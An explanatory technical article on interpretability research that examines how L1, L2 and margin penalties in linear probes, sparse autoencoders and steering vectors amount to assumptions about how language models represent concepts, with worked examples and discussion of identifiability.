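# What L1, L2 and margin objectives assume about how models represent concepts

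## Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. Researchers often want to know whether a language model represents a concept, such as a sentence being true or a text being in French, and in what form. They mostly use one of three tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from the network's internal state. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, splits the state into a sum of parts and needs no labels. Researchers add a *steering vector* to the state to change what the model does. All three tools use vectors, and many vectors usually fit the data equally well, so the choice among them depends on a preference built into the method.

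### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. That list is the token's *activation* at that layer. Its length d is usually in the thousands: 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. An activation x is therefore a point in d-dimensional space. To find how far it lies along a direction w, one computes the dot product w·x, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. (If w has length one, the dot product is exactly that distance.)

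The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in this space. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, an activation is a weighted sum:

x = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + …

Here uᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. The activation must be a linear function of these strengths, but the strengths can depend on the text in any way. For example, in word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. One reason to expect this pattern is that most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in a single step.

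In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as a model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and they argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

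Here, *concept direction* means a vector in activation space that a researcher takes to stand for a concept, such as "this statement is true", whether or not the model uses that vector.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. *Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is feasible because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

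*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how two dimensions can represent three concepts, and of when this fails. Each concept has a unit vector, and the three vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the dot products of the activation with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. It is also zero when no concept is present, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish the two cases.

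Superposition works when few concepts are present at once, which is the main argument for building sparsity into the tools used to find concepts.

### Four ways to measure a vector

The tools differ in which vectors they treat as small or simple. The table applies the four relevant measures to the vector (3, 0, −4) and to (0, 0, 5), which is the first vector rotated onto one axis.

| Measure | Rule | (3, 0, −4) | (0, 0, 5) |
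|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero entries | 2 | 1 |
| L1 norm | sum of absolute values | 7 | 5 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 5 |
| Max-norm | largest absolute entry | 4 | 5 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a vector doesn't change its L0. The L2 norm is ordinary length, and rotating a vector doesn't change it. The other three depend on the axes, so they make sense mainly where the axes mean something. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture sets it apart, such as a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. They reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. The residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, is one of their examples of a space without a privileged basis. A great deal of probing and steering happens there.

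### The probe

A linear probe computes a score from an activation:

score = w·x + b

A positive score means "concept present" and a negative one "absent". The points with score zero form a flat boundary, and w, which is perpendicular to that boundary, serves as the concept direction. To fit w and b, researchers collect labelled examples, with y = +1 where the concept is present and y = −1 where it is not, and minimize the average *logistic loss*,

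log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x + b))).

A correct score of 2 costs about 0.13. The same score on the wrong side costs about 2.13.

A *penalty* is an extra term in the loss that makes some solutions cost more than others. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, for example, add (λ/2)‖w‖₂², half the squared L2 norm of the weights times a number λ that sets how much length costs relative to misfit. An L1 penalty, λ‖w‖₁, drives many weights to exactly zero, whereas a squared L2 penalty shrinks them and in general leaves them non-zero. A *constraint* forbids what a penalty charges for: it might require ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and leave the loss alone. For a loss as well behaved as the logistic one, every strength of a norm penalty gives the same answer as some hard limit on that norm, so the choice between the two forms matters less than the choice of norm. (One can also read a penalty as a prior, a statement about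 which answers were likely before the data came in.)

The *margin* of a probe is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, so it depends on the norm used to measure distance. For a probe with w = (3, 0, −4) and b = 0, an example with score 10 is 10/5 = 2 from the boundary in ordinary L2 distance. In the max-norm, which measures a move by its largest change to any single entry, the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, because the first and third entries can both shift by that amount at the same time. The boundary with the widest margin may therefore be different under a different norm.

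### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation x and computes

z = g(Wx + b), and from it a rebuilt activation Dz.

The vector z is the *code*. Each of its entries is the strength of one *latent*, and the matching column of D is that latent's dictionary vector. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in the activation. The function g sets most entries of z to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, does this by replacing negative numbers with zero. Most versions also add a fixed offset to Dz. The word "latent" is deliberately neutral because researchers want to find out whether a latent corresponds to any concept in the model.

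Training minimizes squared error plus a sparsity term:

‖x − Dz‖₂² + λR(z)

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the objective of sparse coding, an older method that finds the code by solving an optimization problem. An SAE computes the code with a single layer instead. R(z) is typically the L1 norm of the code, but a variant called JumpReLU penalizes L0, the number of active latents. TopK, another variant, replaces the penalty with a constraint, keeping the k largest latents and zeroing the rest. The L1 version also needs a constraint on the length of the dictionary vectors. Without it, training could double every dictionary vector and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

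### The steering vector

Steering replaces an activation while the model is running:

x becomes x + αv

The vector v is the steering direction, and the number α sets the steering strength. A researcher can take v from a probe, as the weight vector w scaled to length one, or from an SAE, as a dictionary vector. The most common method is the *mean difference*, which is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. This formula has no penalty term and gives a unique answer, but it is still a rule for choosing a direction, and the data don't determine whether to use it or a probe's rule.

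### Why the data leave room for choice

With 200 sentences and activations of 4,096 entries each, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of the sentences. This follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which flat boundaries through the origin can split p points in N dimensions into two classes. Now add a point. Each old split survives, with the new point on one side or the other. If some boundary that makes the old split also passes through the new point, a small nudge puts the point on either side, so that split counts twice. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(p, N−1) such splits, and

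C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

Starting from a single point and repeating the step gives C(p, N) as twice the sum of the first N binomial coefficients of p−1. When p is no larger than N, the sum includes all the coefficients, so C(p, N) is 2ᵖ, the number of possible labellings. When p = 2N, C(p, N) is exactly half of 2ᵖ. The theorem assumes only that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of N or fewer points is linearly independent.

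A probe can therefore separate the 200 sentences perfectly even if a coin flip assigned the labels, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence of a concept. It also does not determine the direction, because at least 3,896 dimensions of the space are at right angles to all 200 activations, and adding any vector u from those dimensions to w changes none of the training scores.

Directions that separate the same training data can disagree on new data. Suppose the activation (2, 1, 0) contains the concept and (−1, −2, 0) does not. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both separate the pair. On a new activation, (1, −3, 0), the first gives a score of 1 and the second −3, so they disagree about whether the concept is present. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called such a point ambiguous. His count implies that when there are no more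 training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. His calculation did not include the tendency of real categories to cluster, which can make most separating directions agree on most new inputs, or the tendency of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the classes.

Once a probe separates the examples, no finite w and b minimize the logistic loss, because multiplying them by a constant greater than 1 always lowers it further. The loss is 0.13 for a correct score of 2, 0.018 for a score of 4 and 0.0003 for a score of 8. With a penalty, the best w and b are finite, as Gao and colleagues note. Without one, different optimizers may settle on different directions, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out for probes on image networks in *Probing the Probes*.

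An SAE can also fit the same activation in more than one way. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) starts from the fact that a signal has no unique decomposition into a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions. Take the activation (1, 1) and a dictionary of three unit vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.41) both rebuild the activation exactly, as does any weighted average of the two. Among these codes, the one that uses only the diagonal has the smallest L1 norm, 1.41. The equal average of the first two codes, (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), has the smallest L2 norm and uses all three vectors. The penalty therefore determines whether a researcher finds one concept or three in the same activation.

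That calculation held the dictionary fixed. In practice, training also fits the dictionary, which allows more possible solutions. Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction alone is not enough to distinguish the model's own directions from others that explain the same activations.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the corresponding argument for steering. Adding a steering vector v with a small strength α changes the model's outputs by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. This is weaker than the result for probes, where counting alone guarantees the spare dimensions. A model usually has far more outputs than its activations have entries, so a nonzero v₀ exists only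 if J has less than full rank, as they argue it effectively does in large models. J also changes with the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. But evaluations of steering rarely look at every output. If a researcher checks a single score on each of 100 prompts, the first-order effect on those scores is given by 100 dot products, and the counting argument applies again. With 4,096-dimensional activations, there is a subspace of at least 3,996 dimensions whose vectors leave all 100 scores unchanged to first order.

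The arithmetic above shows that there are many candidate directions for a concept such as truthfulness, refusal or French, but not that they differ in any way that matters. If they all lie close together, or give the same labels on every text anyone cares about, the rule that chooses among them is a technical detail. If they point to different neurons, suggest different numbers of concepts, or steer the model differently, part of what a researcher reports about the model is a consequence of the norm.

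## When a penalty amounts to an assumption

Choosing a penalty is formally the same as choosing a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers. It is less clear that a penalty is therefore an assumption about the model, because people also add penalties for reasons other than expressing a prior belief, and the formal link is weaker than it looks.

### From prior to penalty

Take a probe with weights w. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, times the prior probability of the weights:

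p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum, so the most probable weights are the ones that minimize

−log p(data | w) − log p(w).

The first term is the logistic loss summed over the examples, because log(1 + exp(−y·score)) is the negative log-probability that a logistic model assigns to the label y. The second term is the penalty.

Suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². The prior density of each weight is proportional to exp(−wᵢ²/2σ²), so the negative log of the joint density is ‖w‖₂²/2σ² plus a constant. This is the squared L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² with λ = 1/σ². If each weight instead has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|wᵢ|/β), the same step gives ‖w‖₁/β plus a constant, which is an L1 penalty with λ = 1/β. A larger λ corresponds to a narrower prior. If the loss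 is an average over n examples instead of a sum, nλ replaces λ in these formulas, so keeping λ fixed while adding data narrows the prior. Most penalties can be interpreted this way, as *Dirichlet-Laplace priors for optimal shrinkage* (2014) points out.

The Gaussian prior has no preferred direction, but the Laplace prior favours directions close to the axes. For example, the weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so a Gaussian prior gives them the same density. Their L1 norms are 5 and 7, so a Laplace prior with β = 1 gives the first e², or about 7.4, times the density of the second.

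### One point, three directions

Suppose the only training example is the activation (3, 1), which contains the concept. A probe without an offset must give it a score of at least 1, so the weights must satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Many weight vectors do, and which of them is smallest depends on the norm.

| Norm minimized | Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm | Max-norm | Angle from first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
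| L2 | (0.30, 0.10) | **0.32** | 0.40 | 0.30 | 18° |
| L1 | (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | **0.33** | 0.33 | 0° |
| Max-norm | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 45° |

When the activation is (3, 1) and the norm of the weights is fixed, the choice of norm determines which weights give the highest score. Under L1, a unit of weight adds 3 to the score on the first entry and 1 on the second, so all of it goes on the first. The max-norm counts only the larger weight, so the smaller one can be raised to match it without increasing the norm. Under L2, the best weights are proportional to the activation.

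All three probes classify the training example correctly, but they classify some other activations differently. On the activation (1, −2), the L2 and L1 probes give positive scores (0.1 and 0.33) and the max-norm probe gives −0.25. On (−1, 4), the L2 and max-norm probes give positive scores (0.1 and 0.75) and the L1 probe gives −0.33.

The angles can be much larger in a realistic number of dimensions. For a single activation whose 4,096 entries come from a standard normal distribution, the L2 solution still points along the activation, the max-norm solution is about 37° away from it, and the L1 solution is about 87° away.

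### The argument, step by step

These calculations suggest an argument about what researchers can conclude from a fitted direction or dictionary:

1. The data do not determine the answer.
2. The penalty does.
3. The answer that the penalty selects is the model's own only if the model has the property that the penalty favours.
4. So a claim about the model that depends on the selected answer also depends on the model having that property.

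A researcher might fit an L1 probe, find twelve non-zero weights and report that the model stores the concept in twelve neurons. If an L2 probe with thousands of non-zero weights fits just as well, the number twelve comes partly from the penalty.

The data determine the answer when the activations span the whole space and the two classes overlap. The logistic loss then has one finite minimum, and a weak penalty barely moves it. These conditions require more examples than dimensions, which many probing datasets don't have. In steering, the data often constrain the choice of vector even less, because researchers judge a vector by a few scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed mean-difference vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each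 and steered with both versions. On average, the trait scores of the outputs differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

The cosine between the mean difference and the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The scores would also be this close if neither vector had much effect at the strength used. That is a real possibility for the pair with cosine −0.54, since those two vectors point in largely opposite directions. The results are good evidence that such scores are too coarse to determine a vector, and weaker evidence that the vectors are interchangeable.

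A penalty can also leave the choice of solution open. If the training point is (1, 1) instead of (3, 1), then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every weighted average of the two have the smallest possible L1 norm, so which one training finds depends on the optimizer or its starting point. In SAEs the starting point matters a great deal. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained TopK SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-70M, from three random starting points. By a strict matching criterion, the runs shared fewer than 2% of the latents in use, so the sparsity constraint alone had not determined a single solution. Adding a squared L2 penalty on the SAE's weights raised the shared fraction to about 35%. But at the one sparsity level for which they give counts, it also cut the number of latents in use from 16,384 to 1,699, and they suspect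 that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

The link between the penalty and the model is also weaker than the third step implies, because a selected direction can be right by luck and the data can correct a wrong prior. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the assumption can be checked. An SAE's sparsity term is a sum over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the matching prior treats the codes of different tokens as independent. It also assumes the same degree of sparsity at every position in a text. Activations from two language models had neither property. The number of dimensions in which they varied, a rough proxy for the number of active concepts, rose steadily with position. The preceding 500 activations accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next one.

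Codes fitted under an independence prior can still come out correlated, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the codes are wrong. But Lubana and colleagues also derive a specific error. If the activations around some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some neighbouring activations. A researcher may then count several concepts where the model has one continuous structure.

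### Penalties as tools for prediction

Many people who add a penalty have no belief about the weights. They add it to improve accuracy on held-out data, and they choose the λ that improves it most. A squared L2 penalty can reduce error by making the weights less sensitive to noise in the sample, whatever the distribution of the true weights. On this view, the penalty is mathematically equivalent to a prior, but using it doesn't require believing that prior.

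Work on the *lasso*, which is least-squares regression with an L1 penalty, supports this view. The lasso estimate is the most probable point of the posterior distribution under a Laplace prior. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2014) studies that whole posterior in a setting with n unknown numbers and one noisy measurement of each. When the true numbers are all zero and λ has its usual value for sparse problems, the lasso estimate is close to the truth, but the posterior places almost no probability near the truth. This happens because λ must be large to push the zero entries to zero, but moderate to allow for the non-zero ones. Castillo and colleagues conclude that the lasso works because of the geometry of the most probable point, not because the Laplace prior describes the unknowns well.

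Using an L1 penalty doesn't commit a researcher to a Laplace prior, but the argument above applies as long as the penalty selected the direction and the claim depends on that selection. Held-out accuracy can justify using a probe as a detector while providing little evidence about its direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this on an image network with 148 visual concepts. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe, collected images without the concept that the probe had wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although none of these positive examples contained the concept, the second probes detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.62. Much of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from things that tend to appear with the concept.

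Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty, because nobody knows the true distribution of concept directions, but that only leaves the choice to the optimizer.

### One penalty, several priors

A different objection is that a penalty doesn't identify a single prior, even though penalties and priors are related. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, points out that the usual reading is only one of several acceptable ones. The derivation above took the *most probable* value as the estimate, but a Bayesian who wants the smallest expected squared error reports the *average* of the posterior instead. For removing Gaussian noise from a signal, Gribonval proved that this average, under any prior, is also the solution of some penalized least-squares problem, whose penalty is generally not minus the log of that prior.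 So you can't tell from the penalty alone whether the estimate is the most probable value under one prior or the average under another.

This ambiguity has a limit. Gribonval (2012), in *Reconciling “priors” and “priors” without prejudice?*, notes that the L1 estimate can't be the posterior average under any prior. One way to see this is that L1 returns exactly zero for a range of small measurements. A posterior average rises with the measurement, at a rate proportional to the remaining uncertainty, so it can't stay flat unless the prior already put all its probability on one value.

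The Laplace reading of L1 has a more basic defect, which is that typical draws from a Laplace distribution are not sparse. None of the entries is exactly zero, and by a formula that Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, derive, the largest 10% of entries hold only about 60% of the squared length of a long vector. The figure for a Gaussian is about 44%, so the difference is modest. The L1 penalty even does badly on data from its supposed prior. If the unknowns are Laplace draws and there are fewer than about 0.15 random linear measurements per unknown, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is more accurate than the L1 solution. (A probe with 200 sentences and 4,096 weights has a ratio of 0.05, although labels are not linear measurements.)

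L1 does well when most of the unknowns are exactly or nearly zero. In the same random-measurement setting, it recovers a vector with k non-zero entries out of N from about 2e·k·log(N/k) measurements. For ten non-zero entries out of 4,096, it needs about 330. The "spike and slab" prior does describe such vectors. Under it, each entry is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution.

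These results change the assumption but don't remove it. Asking for which models the procedure returns the right answer is a safer way to identify the assumption than treating the exponential of minus the penalty as a prior. L1 on probe weights returns the right answer for models in which few neurons carry the concept, whatever the distribution of their weights.

### When more data settles the question

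With enough data, the prior often stops mattering. Suppose a researcher measures one weight n times, with noise of variance 1, and has a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The most probable value is n/(n+1) times the average measurement. The prior halves the estimate after one measurement, but lowers it by only about 1% after 100. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends this to many models with a fixed number of parameters. But it requires the answer to be *identifiable*, meaning that different answers would produce different data. If two answers predict the same data, the prior alone determines their relative probability, however much data the researcher collects.

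*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem affects a whole research programme, which aimed to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as shape, position and colour, without labels. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian factors, then so are (z₁+z₂)/√2 and (z₁−z₂)/√2. A generator built on the mixed factors can produce exactly the same images as one built on the originals, so no one can tell from the images which factors are the real ones. The theorem covers every set of independent factors with a probability density, including those whose distribution a rotation would change. For any such set, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the overall distribution the same.

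Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs assumptions in both the method and the data. The method must favour some solutions over others, and those solutions must be correct for the kind of data used. They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The seed and penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

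The theorem concerns arbitrary generators. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian factors, a classical result shows that the factors can be recovered. SAEs assume a linear mixture, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail, only that recovering the factors requires assumptions such as linearity. Hindupur and colleagues extend the same reasoning to the SAE's encoder.

SAEs have a further difficulty, because the number of unknowns grows with the data. Every new activation needs its own code, with more strengths than the activation has entries. More activations help determine the dictionary, which they all share, but each code depends mainly on its own activation. Requiring few latents to be active makes the problem solvable in principle, though not always in practice. For example, the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can rebuild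 the activation (2, 1) in several ways. The first two vectors do so with strengths 2 and 1, the first and third with 1 and 1.41, and the last two with 2.12 and 0.71. Each of these codes has two active latents, so counting active latents doesn't distinguish them.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but activates different latents on some of them. SAEs with identical dictionaries can therefore still produce different codes. The dictionary itself may also be wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on synthetic data with known concept directions, in which some SAEs reached almost zero reconstruction error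 without recovering any of those directions.

Not every overcomplete dictionary has this problem. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two training runs must nearly agree on both dictionary and codes if reconstruction is accurate, latents have nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors whether they are active on the same input or on different ones, and the combinations of active latents are varied enough. On synthetic data, their best SAE came close to perfect agreement, but agreement was lower on real activations. Two standard TopK SAEs, each trained on Pythia-160M with 512 million tokens, had matched dictionary vectors with an average cosine of 0.81. Only about 40% of the latents that either run activated on a given token were active in both. The modified SAE that did best on synthetic data did no better, at 38%.

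### Weights, codes, dictionaries and edits

The assumption behind a norm also depends on the vector it is applied to. The equation from the one-point example, 3a + b = 1, occurs in all the tools, and its smallest L1 solution is always a = 1/3, b = 0, but the interpretation of that solution changes from tool to tool.

| What a and b are | What 3 and 1 are | Meaning of the L1 solution |
|---|---|---|
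| Probe weights on two neurons | The activation | The first neuron is enough to detect the concept |
| Strengths of two latents in a code | The latents' dictionary entries for one neuron | Only the first latent is active on this token |
| Two latents' dictionary entries for one neuron | The latents' strengths | Only the first latent contributes to this neuron |
| Changes to two neurons in an edit | How strongly the output responds to each neuron | Changing the first neuron alone is the smallest edit |

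Unlike an L1 penalty on probe weights or dictionary entries, an L1 penalty on codes doesn't depend on the neuron axes, because rotating the activations, encoder and dictionary together leaves every code unchanged. The penalty on codes assumes that few concepts are present at once and makes no assumption about neurons, so evidence that concepts are sparse in text supports the L1 penalty in an SAE but not an L1 probe.

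Other parts of the training setup can change which weights a penalty affects. Jedryszek and Crook write their L2 penalty as a sum over the encoder and dictionary weights, but in their language-model experiments they fix every dictionary vector at length one. The dictionary's share of the penalty is then constant, so only the encoder's share affects training.

When a researcher edits an activation, the norm of the steering vector measures how far the activation moves. Among steering vectors with the same first-order effect on the output, the one with the smallest L2 norm has no component in the directions that leave the output unchanged. The model's own activations may well have such a component when the concept is present. The smallest edit therefore shows which changes the later layers respond to, but it can differ from the actual difference between activations with and without the concept.

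## L2 penalties on probes and the choice of scale

Many linear probes have a squared L2 penalty only because the software adds one by default. Python's scikit-learn applies it to logistic regression unless the user turns it off. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) notes that the official code for *concept activation vectors*, probe directions used to measure how strongly a concept influences a classifier's output, also applies it when fitting a logistic regression. The penalty favours directions along which activations vary a lot, though it favours no neuron over another, and those directions depend on the units of the activations.

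### Rotations and neurons

Let Q be any rotation of activation space. The weights Qw give the rotated activation Qx the same score that w gives x, and Qw has the same L2 norm as w. Rotating all the activations therefore rotates the fitted probe with them and changes nothing else, so the penalty can't explain why an L2 probe has a large weight on a particular neuron.

The L2 penalty spreads weight across neurons that carry the same signal. If two neurons always have equal values, the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) give identical scores, but the penalty prefers (1, 1) because its squared length is 2 rather than 4. This matters when researchers use probe weights to rank neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) used six methods to rank the neurons of BERT, an older language model, by their importance for parts of speech. A new classifier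 trained on the top 30 neurons reached 95% accuracy with the L2 probe's ranking, 93% with an L1 probe's and 92% with a ranking by mean difference. But the L2 ranking overlapped less with the consensus of all six methods (0.36, against 0.47 for L1 and 0.53 for mean difference). Fan and colleagues distrust the accuracy figures because a linear classifier favours rankings produced by linear classifiers, but agreement between methods doesn't prove that a ranking is right either.

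### The ridge solution

The effect on direction is easiest to calculate for *ridge regression*, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares and adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared error. Let δ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how activations vary around the average of their own class. If the two classes are equally large, setting the derivative to zero gives

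(Σ + ¼δδᵀ + λI)w = ½δ.

The term ¼δδᵀw is a multiple of δ, so it can move to the right-hand side without changing the direction there. The result is

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

At λ = 0, w is Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the class averages relative to the spread within each class. As λ grows, λI dominates Σ and w turns towards δ.

The eigenvectors of Σ show what happens in between. They are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. Along an eigenvector with variance s, the component of w is the component of δ divided by s + λ. Compared with the unpenalized solution, the penalty multiplies that component by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps about 99% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. Low-variance directions lose more because a probe needs large weights on them to change its score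 much, and the penalty grows with the size of the weights.

In this example, δ = (1, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], so w ∝ (1 + λ, −0.9). The values in the last column hold for normally distributed classes of equal size.

| λ | Direction of w | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 87% |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.91 | 79% |
| 10 | (11, −0.9) | 0.997 | 71% |

The second neuron has the same average in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. But its fluctuations nearly match those of the first neuron, so subtracting it cancels most of the noise. The variance is 1.9 along the eigenvector (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), and δ has equal components along both. The unpenalized probe therefore weights (1, −1) 19 times as heavily as (1, 1). This ratio falls to 2.6 at λ = 1 and 1.2 at λ = 10. A researcher who judges importance by the weights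 would report two important neurons at λ = 0 and one at λ = 10.

One argument for favouring high-variance directions is that an unpenalized probe is most likely to fit noise in low-variance ones. With n examples, the sampling error in δ along a direction of variance s is about 2√(s/n), and dividing by s turns this into 2/√(ns), which is large when s is small. The argument against is that the low-variance directions may contain the concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) points out that a few outlier dimensions dominate the variance of transformer activations, and suggests that rescaling helps with sentence embeddings because it amplifies low-variance directions "where concepts live". If so, a strong L2 penalty shrinks the part of the probe that matters most.

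### From the mean difference to the widest margin

Most probes use the logistic loss, which has no such formula, but the ridge solution is still a useful guide to it. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that replacing logistic-regression directions with Fisher directions left their similarity measure almost unchanged on activations from Llama and Qwen models. The two ends of the logistic path can be derived directly with simple algebra.

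When the penalty is very strong, the weights are tiny and every score is close to zero. Near zero, the logistic loss is approximately linear, log(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ 0.69 − m/2, where m is the score times the label. Minimizing the average of this approximation plus (λ/2)‖w‖₂² gives w ≈ δ/(4λ) for classes of equal size, so the probe points along δ, the difference between the class means.

When the penalty is very weak and the data are separable, the probe approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved this in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. Suppose two weight vectors of length one both separate 200 examples, and their lowest correct scores are 1 and 0.8. Multiplying both vectors by 30 raises those scores to 30 and 24. For large scores the loss is about exp(−score), so the lowest-scoring example has a loss of about exp(−30) under the first vector and exp(−24) under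 the second, which is about 400 times as large. Even if all 200 examples had the lowest score under the first vector, its total loss would still be smaller. As λ goes to zero, the best length grows without limit, and eventually the lowest score alone determines which direction has the smaller loss.

The theorem also covers the hinge loss of the *support vector machine*, another standard linear classifier, which therefore has the same limit as logistic regression. It doesn't cover Fisher's discriminant, which need not have the widest margin on separable data. The ridge and logistic paths therefore both start at the mean difference but can end at different directions.

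For example, suppose the activations (1, 0) and (1, 4) contain the concept and (−1, 0) and (−1, −4) do not. Logistic regression with different penalties gives these probes:

| λ | Weights | Angle from first axis |
|---|---|---|
| very large | proportional to (1, 2) | 63° |
| 10 | (0.045, 0.082) | 61° |
| 0.1 | (1.25, 0.57) | 24° |
| 0.001 | (4.70, 0.79) | 9° |
| approaching 0 | proportional to (1, 0) | 0° |

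All of them classify the four activations perfectly. Probes approach the widest margin slowly as the penalty weakens, so a probe with a weak penalty may still be some way from it.

Researchers usually present these methods as alternatives. Wenkmann and Garreau list the support vector machine, logistic regression and the mean difference as different ways to compute a concept activation vector. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) compared logistic regression with the mean difference on five concepts in four language models. They used an L2 penalty to reduce overfitting, and found that logistic regression detected the concepts better. A stronger penalty would have moved their logistic probe towards the mean difference, so the comparison is partly one between penalty strengths. Whether a strong or weak penalty is better for steering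 is a separate question. They also mention that the mean difference is Fisher's discriminant for classes that vary equally in all directions. For such classes, Σ in the ridge formula is a multiple of the identity matrix, so λ has no effect on the direction.

### Units

The effect of an L2 penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation becomes ten times as large, weights one-tenth the size give the same scores at a hundredth of the penalty. In the ridge example, the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.91 with the mean difference when λ = 1, but multiplying the activations by ten lowers the cosine to 0.75 at the same λ. Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer, so using one λ throughout penalizes the later layers less.

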